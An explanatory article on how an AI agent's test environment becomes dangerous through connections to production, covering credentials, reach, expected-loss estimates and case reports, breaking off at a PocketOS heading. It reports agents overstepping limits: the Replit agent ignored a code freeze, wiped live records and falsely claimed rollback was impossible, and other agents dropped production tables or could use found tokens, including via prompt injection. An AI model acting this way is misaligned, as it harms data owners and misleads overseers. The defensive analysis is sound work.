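# How the risk of an AI agent's test environment depends on its connections to production

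## Test environments, production and the connections between them

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools. A tool is a function or service the agent can call, such as a shell for running commands, a database client or an email sender. A test environment is any setting where people develop, try or evaluate an agent before live use or apart from it. Production is the systems and data that real users or organisations depend on. Most testing of agents is ordinary product work, but some is capability evaluation, which measures what a model can do, often with the deployed version's safeguards switched off.

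Teams generally mean to keep test and production apart. But a test environment consists mostly of connections to a model, databases, outside services, and stores of files and passwords, and what a test can affect depends on where those connections lead. A test can delete real records if it is connected to a production database, or reach machines that belong to somebody else if it is connected to the open internet.

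### One tool call, from request to effect

A language model only produces output, and another program has to act on it. *How tool use works*, a developer guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, says that "the model never runs anything on its own."

Suppose a company is testing an agent that tidies customer records. The agent has one tool, `run_query`, which sends commands to a database. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide divides the use of such a tool into five steps, and Anthropic describes nearly the same loop.

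1. The company's application sends a request to the model endpoint, the network address at which it calls the model. The request contains the task and a description of `run_query`. The application attaches an API key, so that the provider will accept the request and bill for it. This key is a credential: a key, token or password that grants access. The set of things a credential permits is its scope.
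2. The model replies with a tool call, a structured piece of text that names `run_query` and supplies an argument. Here the argument is a command to delete every customer record that lacks an email address.
3. The application reads the argument, looks up the database's address and password in its settings, connects, and runs the command. The password is another credential, with its own scope, and this is the moment at which the rows disappear.
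4. The application sends the result ("412 rows deleted") back to the model, along with the conversation so far.
5. The model either requests another tool call or writes its final answer.

Any damage happens when the application runs the command. According to Anthropic, the model receives the tool's description and the result, but never the code in between. The delete command can therefore be identical whether the address leads to a scratch database or to the company's live customer data. The model cannot determine which it is unless the description or the returned data contains a clue.

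Anthropic runs the code for web search, web fetching and a few other tools on its own servers, not on the developer's side. If a team blocks all egress (network traffic leaving an environment) from its test machine except calls to the model, these fetches will still go through because they start on Anthropic's servers.

A shell is more complicated than a database tool with one fixed password, because the commands the model writes run with whatever access the machine already has through saved logins, configuration files and keys in environment variables. *Ambient authority* is the usual name for credentials and permissions that code gets automatically from the place where it runs. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) treats its leakage as a risk of how people build and deploy agents, which can occur without an attacker feeding the agent hostile text.

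Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, by the engineers Lance Martin, Gabe Cemaj and Michael Cohen, describes an early design of the company's own product in which one container held both the access tokens and the code that Claude wrote. (A container is a walled-off section of a computer with its own view of files and network.) An attacker who planted instructions in material the agent was reading (prompt injection) could obtain the tokens just by making the agent look around its own environment. The engineers considered narrowing the tokens' scope, but judged that this would rely on an assumption about what a model cannot do with a limited token, and that such assumptions keep failing as models improve. Instead, they moved the tokens out of the container. A proxy, a program that relays requests, now fetches the token from a vault and makes the outside call.

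This arrangement stops an agent from stealing a key but still lets the agent use it. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) reports a small test of such an arrangement on a single platform. All five probes of whether the key went only to its intended host passed, as did both probes for keys in the process environment. The positive control matters more here, because the result counted only if an authenticated call to the intended service succeeded, which confirmed that the agent could still act with the key without being able to read it.

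### Tiers, and why one environment can span several

Software teams usually keep a series of environments and move each new release through them in order. In development, programmers write changes and run them, often on their own machines. In the test tier, colleagues and automated checks test the changes. Staging resembles production most closely, and teams use it to rehearse a release. The release then goes to production. The names of these environments and the boundaries between them vary a good deal from company to company.

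Under ordinary engineering practice, a staging environment can contain connections to production. The Twelve-Factor App is a set of guidelines for building web applications. Its section *III. Config* defines configuration as everything likely to vary between running copies of an application, such as database addresses and the credentials for outside services. The code stays the same in every copy. The section also says that teams should manage each setting separately and never group settings under names such as "test" or "production". Under *IV. Backing services*, a team should therefore be able to replace a local database with a cloud-hosted one by changing only the address and login in the configuration.

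This is sensible advice, and it makes software much easier to move between environments. It also means a single line of text may be all that separates a test database from a production one. If an application has twelve settings, eleven can point to staging while the twelfth points to the system customers use, and the program will run without reporting an error.

Code moves from development towards production, but teams often copy data in the other direction because realistic tests need realistic records. A staging environment may therefore run unreleased code on customer data copied from production the night before, with a payment setting, also from production, that connects it to the service real customers are using.

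Some of these crossings are accidental, and others are deliberate because substitutes are imperfect. Fidelity is how closely a copy or stand-in behaves like the real thing. The Twelve-Factor App's *X. Dev/prod parity* warns that even small differences between a lightweight local database and the production one can make code fail after it has passed every test. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) describes an agent whose sandbox ran an older version than production. The agent could not query the sandbox's database directly, and the deadlocks (transactions stuck waiting for one another) it was meant to investigate only arose under production's simultaneous load. A team in that position has a legitimate reason to want a live connection. The paper recommends read-only, audited access to the production database and advises against handing over raw database credentials.

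### Production status

An environment's name is a poor guide to its risk, so it is more useful to ask where each connection leads. A connection's production status describes where it leads and has three possible values.

A connection is *live* if it leads to a resource that real users or organisations depend on. It is a *copy* if it leads to a separate working version with its own stored state, which the agent's actions change. Examples include a database restored from a backup and a simulated service, such as a working replica of an online shop or a ticketing system. Vendor test modes, which are non-live versions of a service that the provider runs and developers reach with separate keys, are usually copies too. A connection is an *imitation* if it leads to a mock, which stands in for a tool and returns prepared or generated answers without affecting anything real.

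Here is how an invented but quite ordinary staging environment might look for the agent that tidies customer records.

| Connection | Where it leads | Production status | What a wrong action could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model endpoint | The provider's normal paid service | Live | Run up a bill; send private text to the provider |
| Customer database | Last night's backup on a second server | Copy | Spoil the copy; reveal real customers' details |
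| Payment service | The vendor's test mode | Copy | Create fake payments |
| Email sender | A function that always answers "sent" | Imitation | Nothing outside the test |
| File storage | The folder that the public website uses | Live | Delete or overwrite files that customers need |

The team would call all of this "staging", but two of the five connections are live, and the file storage is the main concern.

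In the database row, deleting records from the backup harms nobody, but the names and addresses in it are real, and an agent that posts them publicly has leaked real data. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) makes this distinction between state safety and data safety. Branching, in which agents work on isolated speculative copies of a live environment, protects the state, but protecting the data takes separate controls on where information may flow.

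An agent's reach is everything it can read, change or contact from its environment, including through credentials it finds there. Exposure is the harm a test could do. It depends on the agent's reach, how likely a harmful action is, and how much of the damage people could undo.

### Sandboxes and mocks

A sandbox is an isolated place to run an agent's code, such as a container or a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). A mock is a stand-in for the systems a tool acts on. People often confuse the two, partly because several vendors call their test modes "sandboxes". The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends test sandboxes that isolate files, network and credentials and also emulate outside services. This is good advice, but using one word for both protections means a team can easily install one and believe it has both.

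A container may prevent anything an agent writes from damaging the host machine. But if the agent has a live key to the company's payment service, it can still issue refunds to real customers, because a refund is a valid request and the container allows connections to that service.

Hiding the key from an agent does not stop the agent from acting on a live service. Docker, which makes widely used container software, describes sandboxes in which the agent sees only a placeholder. A proxy on the host machine inserts the real credential into each matching outgoing request, so the agent's requests still reach the live service. Anthropic's guide to deploying agents securely also warns that when a proxy restricts traffic to a list of approved domains, the agent can still send data to any domain on the list.

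Some tools run outside the sandbox. Inspect is an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to UK AISI's *Sandboxing*, Inspect executes tool calls in the main process that runs the evaluation, and tools then pass work such as shell commands into an isolated environment. An email tool written as a plain function, without this hand-off, would run in the main process, outside the container that confines the shell. A container mainly provides host isolation, which is one of three kinds in UK AISI's sandboxing protocol: host (whether the model can escape onto the underlying machine), tooling (which tools the model has, and whether it can execute code) and network (what it can contact).

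A developer can also make the reverse mistake by mocking the database and the email sender but running the agent on a laptop with an ordinary shell. The agent can then use the developer's own cloud login through that shell.

### A test account at Microsoft

Formal rules for separating test systems from production existed before AI agents, and so did failures to keep them separate. One of the best documented failures began in late November 2023, when a group got into Microsoft's corporate email. Microsoft calls the group Midnight Blizzard, and the US and UK governments attribute it to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January 2024 and disclosed it a week later (Microsoft, 2024).

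The attackers got in through an old test account. In a longer technical explanation of 25 January, Microsoft (2024) said the attackers used a password spray, trying a few common passwords against a limited set of accounts and keeping the number of attempts low to avoid notice. The account they got into belonged to a "legacy, non-production test tenant" (a tenant is an organisation's own separate space in Microsoft's cloud) and lacked multifactor authentication, the extra check beyond a password.

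In the old test system, the attackers found a test application with elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment. Without that application, they should have gained little beyond the test system itself. It was an OAuth application, a program that reaches data through permissions someone has granted it, without needing a person's password. The attackers created more OAuth applications and a new user account to approve them in the corporate environment. They then used the old test application to grant the new ones a role that gives access to mailboxes in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email system. This let them read the mail of some senior leaders and of employees in cybersecurity, legal and other functions.

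Microsoft did not specify which permissions the test application held. Andy Robbins, the creator of the security tool BloodHound, complained about this to The Stack, a technology news site. He suggested, while admitting that he was speculating, that one particular permission would have been enough to take full control of the corporate tenant.

In January Microsoft had found no evidence that the attackers reached production systems or source code. In March Microsoft (2024) reported that they had used information from the stolen email to get into some source code repositories and internal systems. They were also trying to use secrets that customers and Microsoft had shared with each other in some of the email. Microsoft still had no evidence that they had compromised the customer-facing systems it hosts.

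The tenant was correctly labelled "non-production", but the label did not reflect its one live connection to production. Microsoft noted that its current policies would require multifactor authentication on such a tenant, which would have made the password spray much harder. The elevated access of a forgotten test application was a separate fault that multifactor authentication would not have fixed. Microsoft's advice to other organisations therefore began with an audit of what every account and application can do.

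The intruders at Microsoft were skilled people who went looking for a way through. Conventional test software follows paths that a programmer wrote in advance, so a live credential within its reach may go unused for years. Anthropic points out in its deployment guide that agents instead generate their actions as they go, from their goals and whatever they have just read. An agent that gets stuck on a task may therefore find and use a credential that nobody intended for it. Even read-only access to a folder of code can be enough for it to find one.

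## How exposure follows from what a test environment can reach

Before a test, a team can find out what an agent will be able to reach, though it can only partly predict how the agent will behave. What the agent can reach depends on four kinds of connection: model endpoints, tools, credentials and data. Each kind exposes something different, and some of the worst outcomes require two kinds at once.

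### Model endpoints

Every agent test has at least one live connection, to the model's provider, unless the team runs the model on its own machines. Every tool result is sent to the model over that connection, so if a tool returns a customer's complaint with her name and address in it, the provider receives those too.

How long the text stays there varies. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which can include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic stores no conversation content by default, except for "Covered Models" such as Claude Fable 5.2, which require 30 days' retention. If automated safety systems flag a session, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years. Neither company trains on this data without the customer's permission.

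Both companies also offer zero data retention, under which they keep no prompts or responses after answering a request. A customer may have this arrangement for its live product but not for its tests. Anthropic enables it separately for each organisation, so a customer that opens a second organisation for testing starts without it there. Anthropic's arrangement also excludes the playground, where developers try out prompts by hand, and batch processing, which is convenient for large test suites and stores data for 29 days. The API does not block batch requests from zero-retention customers, so a developer can send data that the arrangement doesn't cover without noticing. At OpenAI, administrators can turn off the retention controls for a single project, and the endpoint for running evaluations stores data until the customer deletes it.

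New models add to the problem. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), some recent models have required customers to allow data retention for safety monitoring, since certain kinds of misuse only become visible across many interactions. Amazon withholds certain models on its Bedrock cloud service until the customer agrees to retention and to sharing data with the model's developer. A company with zero retention that wants to try one of Anthropic's Covered Models can turn on 30-day retention for a single workspace, a subdivision of its account, without changing the others. The workspace for trying out new models may then be the only one where the provider stores what the agent reads, which would make it a bad place to load a recent copy of the customer database.

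Test traffic can also stop the live product. Providers limit how much a customer may spend and how fast it may send requests, and tests often draw on the same allowance as production. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, these limits apply to the whole organisation, and the Start tier has a monthly spending cap of $500. If a company on that tier left a test agent looping over a weekend, the agent could use up the cap and stop the company's customer-facing agent too. Access returns on the first of the next month, unless the company obtains a higher limit sooner. A company can set a lower limit for its test workspace, but a workspace without one can use up the whole organisation's allowance.

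Other providers apply their limits at different levels. OpenAI sets rate limits for both organisations and projects, and some families of models share one limit, so heavy testing on one model may slow production on another. Microsoft assigns quota by subscription, region and model, so staging and production deployments of the same model compete for quota if they share a subscription and region. According to *Manage Workspace usage and limits* by Mistral AI, a French model developer, all the keys in a workspace share its rate limits, and the workspace's API access is suspended when it reaches its monthly spending limit.

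OpenAI notes that hard spending limits, unlike spend alerts, stop traffic and can block legitimate requests. If tests share a project with production, a runaway test agent can therefore use up the limit and shut off the live service. With a separate test project, a hard limit caps the cost of a runaway agent without this risk.

The model behind a test endpoint may not be the one that customers use. Each model deployment on Microsoft's Foundry platform has its own update policy, so Microsoft moves some deployments to a new default version automatically and leaves others on a fixed version until somebody upgrades them. Customers can also attach different content filters, which block harmful prompts and answers, to different deployments. A team could test one version behind strict filters while its customers use a newer version behind looser ones, and the team could then infer little about production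 from a low rate of harmful actions in those tests. Capability evaluations often run with weaker safeguards than production because evaluators switch safeguards off on purpose, and that can make a harmful action during the test more likely.

The key to the endpoint is also worth protecting, because anyone who holds it can run up charges and may be able to access stored data. According to Anthropic's *Workspaces*, uploaded files and message batches belong to a workspace, and a key for that workspace can access them. An agent that can read its own model key may therefore be able to fetch documents that a different application uploaded to the same workspace.

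### Tools

A tool can read, write, send something outward or spend money. A shell can do all four.

Reading changes nothing, but what the agent reads may include a password to another system. Writing includes edits and deletions, which people can often reverse if they have a good backup. Sending outward includes emails, chat messages, public posts and ordinary web requests, since an agent can put data into the address it visits. Nobody can reliably recall what has been sent. Spending includes refunds, rented servers and calls to paid services, and a company may recover some of that money by asking for it.

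tianpan.co's *The Sandbox Your Agent Didn't Notice Was Real*, a post on a software blog, recommends sorting tool calls by whether people can reverse them, and counts reading from a database as reversible. That is true of the database, which is the same afterwards. It is not true of the data once a copy has gone out in a prompt or an email.

The post opens with a story about a staging environment that seemed carefully built. It had a read-only copy of the database, a mock payment account, and invented users with addresses on a domain nobody owned. The email tool had used the vendor's test tier, which allowed only five emails an hour, until a developer revising templates swapped in the production key for an afternoon and forgot to swap it back. Two sprints later, the agent rehearsed a procedure for overdue accounts and sent a payment notice to a real former customer, whose address came from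 an old export the developer had used to fill in test records. The team then checked its other tools and found a chat connection that posted to the company's real alerts channel and an analytics tool that had been adding every staging run to the production figures.

The post names no company and offers no records, so it illustrates a mechanism but doesn't show how often this happens. The mechanism is plausible because the developer had a practical reason for the swap and all the agent's tools looked alike to the model. The post also has a warning about the obvious remedy of writing "(STAGING)" in each tool's description. Somebody will eventually copy a description without updating it, and the agent will then act on a false label.

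### Credentials

A tool's code may limit it to one job, such as looking up an order. But if the agent can read the password the tool uses, it can bypass the tool and do anything the password permits. A credential's permissions are therefore a better guide to exposure than the tool's name.

A key's scope may or may not be limited to one environment. Anthropic suggests separate workspaces for development, staging and production, and some of its keys work in only one workspace. Others work in any workspace their owner can access, and each request specifies the workspace in a header, a line of settings sent with the request. A mistake in the staging agent's settings cannot affect production's files if the agent has a single-workspace key, but with a broader key, changing that one line is enough to reach them. Customers can also use broader keys to manage workspaces, presumably within the limits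 of the owner's role. Archiving a workspace also archives every key created for it and cannot be undone, so an administrator's broader key in a staging environment could permanently shut down the production agent.

A key's lifetime matters because people forget about keys. OpenAI's *Production best practices* recommends an expiry date for every project key. Administrators can also enforce a maximum lifetime, but that limit applies only to new keys, so it won't affect a five-year-old key in a forgotten settings file. An Anthropic key that belongs to a service account (an identity for a program rather than a person) keeps working after its creator has left the workspace.

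### Data

Test data may be real, masked or synthetic. Real data usually comes from production. Masked data is real data with the identifying details removed or replaced, and synthetic data is invented.

Real records can leak, and they make other connections more dangerous. An email tool with a live key does little harm if every address is on a domain nobody owns. In the blog post's story, a former customer received a demand for money only because the company had left both a live key and a real address in place.

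Masking lowers the risk but does not remove it. A script can replace every entry in the name column and still miss a free-text note such as "Mrs Okafor rang again about her late husband's account". A postcode, a birth date and a list of purchases may also identify one person without a name. Synthetic records contain nobody's secrets, but a carelessly invented phone number may belong to a real person.

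Stored text often contains credentials too. Customers paste passwords into support tickets, and colleagues email keys to each other. In the Microsoft intrusion described above, the attackers used information from stolen email to get into further systems. A copy of a mailbox or ticket archive can therefore give access to other systems, though a team listing its connections may see the copy as passive data.

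### Working out reach

Since one connection can lead to another, a list of direct connections is only the start. A team can work out the rest with a simple procedure:

1. List everything the test environment connects to directly, including the machine the agent runs on.
2. Search everything on the list that the agent can read for credentials. Look in environment variables, saved logins, settings files, old logs and the test data.
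3. For each credential, add every resource that it opens and that the network allows the agent to contact.
4. If the list has grown, go back to step 2 with the new items. If it has not, stop.

In symbols, let R₀ be the set of direct connections. Each round then gives

Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ ∪ {everything that a credential readable in Rₖ opens}

and the agent's reach is the set at which Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ. The procedure always ends, because there are only so many resources and the list never shrinks.

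Suppose a company is testing an agent that handles refunds. The agent has a live email service, a folder of code, and mocks for payments, orders, customer records and stock. In the first round of a search for what the agent can reach, someone finds an old settings file in the folder with a token for the company's entire cloud account. The token gives access to the production database, the file storage and a vault of passwords. In the second round, they find the live key for the payment service in the vault. They find nothing new in the third round, so the search stops. Although the team mocked the payment tool, the agent can still reach the live payment service by using the token to get the key.

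A found token of this sort is not a far-fetched assumption: an agent working for PocketOS, a software company, deleted live data with one.

Besides finding existing credentials, an agent may be able to create new accounts and permissions, as the intruders at Microsoft did, and the procedure doesn't cover this. Step 2 should therefore include any permission to issue keys or change other accounts' rights. The procedure also relies on somebody knowing what each credential gives access to, and finding that out for an old token may take real investigation.

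The resources a test environment can reach set an upper limit on its exposure. They include some that the agent could touch but won't in most runs, so the next step is to weigh them.

### Expected loss over many runs

For each resource within reach, a team can estimate three numbers. Let p be the chance that a single run includes a harmful action on that resource, c the cost of that action, and v the share of the cost that people could recover. Over N runs, the expected loss is

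N × Σ p × c × (1 − v)

where Σ means adding up the terms for every reachable resource. "Expected" has its statistical sense here: it is the average loss if the company could repeat the whole set of tests many times over.

Suppose the company puts its refund agent through 1,000 test runs. The four mocks can't affect any real system, so c is zero for each. For the live email key, the team guesses that one run in 1,000 will send a bad message to a real customer, costing $200 in apologies and staff time. Nobody can unsend an email, so v is zero. The expected loss is 1,000 × 0.001 × $200 = $200, which most managers would accept.

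After somebody finds the cloud token, the team treats everything the token gives access to as a single resource, guesses that one run in 100,000 would use it destructively, and puts the damage at $2,000,000. If the backups are in the same account, the agent could delete them too, so v is zero again.

| Reachable resource | p per run | c | v | Expected loss over 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four mocked tools | Any | $0 | – | $0 |
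| Live email key | 0.001 | $200 | 0 | $200 |
| Cloud token, backups in the same account | 0.00001 | $2,000,000 | 0 | $20,000 |
| Cloud token, backups outside the account | 0.00001 | $2,000,000 | 0.95 | $1,000 |

Although the token is a hundred times less likely to cause trouble than the email key, it contributes a hundred times as much to the expected loss. Moving the backups outside the account cuts the token's share from $20,000 to $1,000 without changing the agent's behavior, and deleting the token would cut it to zero. A team that skipped the reach procedure would have estimated the expected loss for the whole environment at $200, when the correct figure on its own assumptions was $20,200.

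The blog post on staging keys is right that an environment with nineteen safe tools and one live one is not 95% safe, because a count of safe tools isn't a useful measure of safety. But the post overstates the risk by calling such an environment 0% safe for any plan that uses the live tool. A live tool that can waste $5 of credit is much less dangerous than one that can empty a database, and the p and c columns distinguish the two.

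The number of runs matters more than people tend to expect. If each run has a chance p of causing harm and the runs are independent, the chance that all N pass without harm is (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one causes harm is then 1 − (1 − p)^N.

| Runs | At least one bad email (p = 0.001) | At least one destructive use of the token (p = 0.00001) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.0% |
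| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | Practically certain | 63% |

A company that runs 200 automated agent tests after every code change, and makes 50 changes a day, reaches a hundred thousand runs in ten days.

The simple loss formula counts every incident, which suits harm that can be repeated, such as sending bad emails. When N is large, it overstates the expected cost of a loss that can happen only once, such as deleting a particular database. The expected cost of a one-time loss is c × (1 − v) × (1 − (1 − p)^N). The two formulas agree to within 1% at 1,000 runs, but at 100,000 runs the simple formula gives $2,000,000 for the token and the corrected one gives about $1,264,000.

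### Unknown probabilities and worst cases

The weak point is p, because the team in the example guessed its value, and a real team would usually have to guess it too.

Testing puts only a loose upper limit on p unless the number of runs is very large. Suppose the refund agent completes 1,000 runs with the token within reach and never misuses it. By a standard statistical calculation, the team can then be 95% confident that p is below about 0.003, which is 300 times its guess of 0.00001. If p were that high, the next 1,000 runs would have a 95% chance of at least one disaster and an expected loss of about $1.9 million. To bring the limit down to its guess, the team would need about 300,000 clean runs in a row. Runs in an environment without the token would give no direct evidence about p.

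The value of p can also change. It is the chance that the agent finds the token, times the chance that it then uses it, times the chance that the use is destructive. If those are 1%, 1% and 10%, p is 0.00001. A faulty mock that returns an error every time could leave the agent stuck and looking for another way to finish the task. If it then finds the token in half the runs and tries it in a fifth of those, p rises to 0.01, a thousand times the original figure, even though nobody has changed the agent or its permissions. Every test that uses the faulty mock has the same problem, so the runs are no longer independent and the percentages in the table no longer apply.

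The recoverable share, v, is often a guess too. A team that has never tried to restore its backups does not know whether v is 0.95. The share also differs by type of harm, because backups can restore deleted records but cannot undo a leak. A resource that holds private data therefore needs two rows in the calculation, one for destruction and one for disclosure.

An average can also mislead when everyone agrees on the inputs. The token's expected loss of $20,000 combines a 99% chance of losing nothing with a 1% chance of losing $2,000,000. A large bank could treat that as roughly equal to a $20,000 expense. A start-up with $500,000 in its account could not, because the larger loss would bankrupt it, so it might sensibly pay more than $20,000 to get rid of the risk. Some of the loss may also fall on customers, who never agreed to the test and whose losses may not appear in the company's estimate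 of c.

The formula is better for comparing arrangements than for producing a budget figure. Removing a token that no test needs lowers the expected loss whatever p is, but the argument for keeping a dangerous connection because the agent is very unlikely to use it depends entirely on p.

### Mandate and authority

Salomon, Shaked and Noga (2026) argue in *The Vulnerability With No CVE* that security teams should record this kind of exposure as a vulnerability before anything goes wrong. (A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of flaws in software products.) All three work at Bluebear Security, which develops security technology for AI coding agents, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

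The argument depends on a distinction between an agent's mandate and its effective authority. The mandate is what the agent has permission to do for a given task. It need not exist as a single document, so reviewers piece it together from instructions, tickets, company policy and approved exceptions. For a particular action, this evidence may support permission, contradict it or leave it unknown. Effective authority is what the agent can actually cause, given its tools, credentials, environment and the controls that work in practice. It is close to reach, but it excludes any action that is reliably blocked, even if a credential would permit it.

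The paper's main example is an anonymised case in which three developers on one team had switched off the setting that makes a coding agent ask for approval before each command, because the requests interrupted their work. Their development environments also contained credentials for production databases. During ordinary debugging, two of the agents issued DROP TABLE commands, which delete a whole table, against production systems. Both tables were temporary ones that the developer had recently made and meant to rebuild. A review found that the commands were authorised, and the company lost no production data.

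In the loss formula, c happened to be about zero both times. But destructive commands against production were evidently not rare on this team, and no control would have distinguished a scratch table from a critical one before the command ran, so the company was relying on the agents to pick the right table.

Salomon and colleagues think that ordinary alert handling goes wrong at this point. A security team would check the two commands, find them harmless and close the alerts, and the agents would keep the same access. On another task, the same access might lead to a copied credential or a change to the company's servers, which a rule written to catch DROP TABLE would miss. The authors therefore want a lasting record of the arrangement itself, which they call an "agentic posture vulnerability". It applies when four conditions hold:

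- The arrangement lasts beyond a single event.
- It affects a kind of task that people approve or routinely expect.
- The agent can cause something consequential.
- That effect goes beyond the mandate, or lacks a check that it should have had, or would leave too little evidence for anyone to trace and govern it.

The record stays open until somebody narrows the agent's authority, adds the missing control or formally accepts the risk.

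The paper also stresses that the problem came from a combination of settings. Agents that run without approvals can do little damage if they can reach only a scratch database, and production credentials are less dangerous if a second person must approve every destructive command. The same reasoning about reach explains why a harmless-looking folder matters if it contains a token. In "collapsed environment boundaries", one of the paper's six recurring patterns, routine development sessions can reach production without any explicit step to cross into it.

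A sceptic could reply that the developers had the same access, that the agents did what the work called for, and that nothing broke. The definition does not fully settle this dispute, because it refers to checks that the task and environment require, and a company that never required approval for deleting production tables could claim that no required check was missing. The paper acknowledges that the boundary is partly a matter of judgement. Still, an agent with a developer's password is in a different position from the developer. The developer who created the scratch table an hour ago remembers which one it is, while the agent has to infer it from names and context, and will have to do so again in every later session.

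The case shows at most that such an arrangement existed at one organisation. The underlying records are confidential, so no outsider can check them. Salomon and colleagues do not claim that the situation is common or that they have found a new type of weakness. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, already lists excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy as causes of what it calls "Excessive Agency". The paper adds a way of keeping track of exposures, but nobody has yet tested whether it works better than handling alerts one by one. Salomon and colleagues suggest measuring whether teams that use such records assign more owners, confirm more fixes and leave exposures open for less time.

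They also acknowledge that effective authority is hard to list in full when an agent discovers credentials, hands work to other agents or changes its environment during a run. The reach procedure has the same difficulty. If a team completes its list in the morning, by the afternoon the agent may have created an account that isn't on it.

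## Case reports of development and staging tasks that deleted live data

Between July 2025 and April 2026, three founders each published a detailed account of an AI agent deleting their live data. One agent was building an app, another was setting up a second website, and the third was doing routine work in a staging environment. Each founder was mistaken about where the agent's commands would take effect. The founders wrote most of the public record and the companies that supplied the tools wrote much of the rest, so most of it comes from people and companies with a reputation to protect.

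### Replit, July 2025

Replit hosts apps and supplies an agent that builds them from plain-language descriptions. Jason Lemkin, a technology investor who founded the business-software community SaaStr, spent nine days using the agent to build a web app around a database of business contacts.

Heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reported that Replit used a single database for previews, testing and production at the time. The agent therefore had write access to live records whenever it worked on the app. SaaStr later wrote that it had never occurred to the team that the database was shared.

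The agent had a file of standing instructions to show every proposed change and wait for permission. Lemkin had also declared a "code and action freeze", and SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. But the freeze was only text that the agent read, and according to SaaStr, Replit had no way to enforce a freeze.

During the freeze, the agent queried the database, got empty results and ran `npm run db:push`, a command that changes a database's structure to match the app's code. The production database lost 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company records. This account comes largely from the agent's messages, which Lemkin published as screenshots. The messages don't show why the database looked empty before the command ran.

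The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back, although a backup existed. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data himself, while Fast Company, as quoted in the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, credited Replit with the recovery. According to heise online, the app was a demo containing real data, and Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent in development had deleted production data and that this "should never be possible". In the same post, which NDTV reproduced, he said Replit had spent the weekend starting to roll out separate development and production databases. He also offered Lemkin a refund and promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything. The Stack dismissed the affair as a social media storm and blamed Lemkin for accepting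 the agent's statement about rollback, which is a fair comment on the damage but doesn't excuse a set-up that let the agent delete production data.

Replit now gives every app a development database, which the agent can change, and a production database, which it can't. The workspace and the published app both read their database's address from a setting named `DATABASE_URL`. Replit gives each a different value, so the agent's sessions connect to the development database. To answer questions about live data, the agent reads a replica, a read-only copy that Replit keeps up to date. This setup protects live records from changes, but the agent can still read real customers' details.

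One route from development to production has to remain, because a live database must change when the app's code does. When the owner publishes a new version, Replit applies any structural changes, such as a deleted column, to production. It flags changes that could remove data, lets the owner try them on a temporary copy of production, and goes ahead only after the owner approves. A careless owner can still lose data, because if someone has renamed a column and the owner doesn't confirm the rename when Replit prompts them, publishing drops the column's contents.

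The separation applies to databases that Replit manages. An app may also connect to an outside database service that its owner added, and Replit advises owners to check the app's stored secrets for such connections. The block on agent changes presumably doesn't extend to those databases. The separation also makes the development database less like the production one. Since December 2025, new development databases have run on different infrastructure, and Replit warns that their storage limits and connection behaviour differ from those in production.

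In *Development Database?*, a thread on Replit's user forum, a user noticed that the label "Development Database" had appeared above a database of live data. Another user explained that Replit had changed the interface before migrating existing apps. Some apps copied from other apps also shared the original's database, because the copy included the database address. Replit shut down those shared databases on 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after Lemkin lost his data.

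### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* describes an incident that began on the evening of 26 February 2026. Grigorev founded DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data and machine-learning engineering. He was moving the website of a second project to AWS, Amazon's cloud service, with the help of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

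He was using Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources to match a written description. Terraform records the resources it manages in a state file. The command `terraform apply` creates any resource that is in the description but missing from the state file, and `terraform destroy` deletes every resource listed in the state file.

Grigorev already had a Terraform set-up for the live course platform. He added the new website to it, which saved perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although Claude had advised him to keep the two apart. The deletion then took four steps:

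1. Grigorev had a new laptop and had left the state file on the old one. Terraform therefore treated the whole course platform as missing and began to create it again. He noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the command, but some duplicates already existed.
2. He asked Claude to find the duplicates and delete them. In an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he added that he had told it explicitly not to touch production.
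3. Meanwhile, he copied the Terraform folder from the old laptop and pointed Claude to it for comparison. Claude unpacked the folder, and the old state file replaced the new one. Grigorev did not notice.
4. Claude proposed `terraform destroy` as a simpler way to finish the clean-up. Grigorev believed that the state file listed only the duplicates, so he let the command run.

It deleted the database, the network, the load balancers and everything else behind the course platform, including two and a half years of students' homework and projects.

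Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small set-up mistake on the new laptop, which left the software without an accurate record of what existed. That mistake explains the duplicates, but Terraform deleted the live database because the missing state file had since been restored and correctly listed that database. The same command would have removed only a few unwanted duplicates an hour earlier, before the file was restored.

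Grigorev was calm at first because AWS took a snapshot of the database every night, but the automated snapshots had been deleted too. He upgraded his support plan, which added about 10% to his AWS bill, and AWS staff found a snapshot that he could not see from his account. They used it to restore the database, including one table with 1,943,200 rows, 24 hours after the deletion.

He then turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, moved the state file to shared online storage, and set up backups that Terraform does not manage. Every night an automated job restores the latest backup into a new database and runs a query to check that it works. When he wrote the post, he was no longer letting agents run Terraform commands.

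Grigorev had considered separate AWS accounts for development and production, but by the time of the interview he had settled for separate Terraform projects in a single account, because he works alone and didn't want the overhead. He still thinks an agent should ideally have no way to reach production, and he knowingly accepts the remaining risk. His description of the incident is easier to trust than most because he blames himself for the loss, not Anthropic or AWS.

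### PocketOS, April 2026

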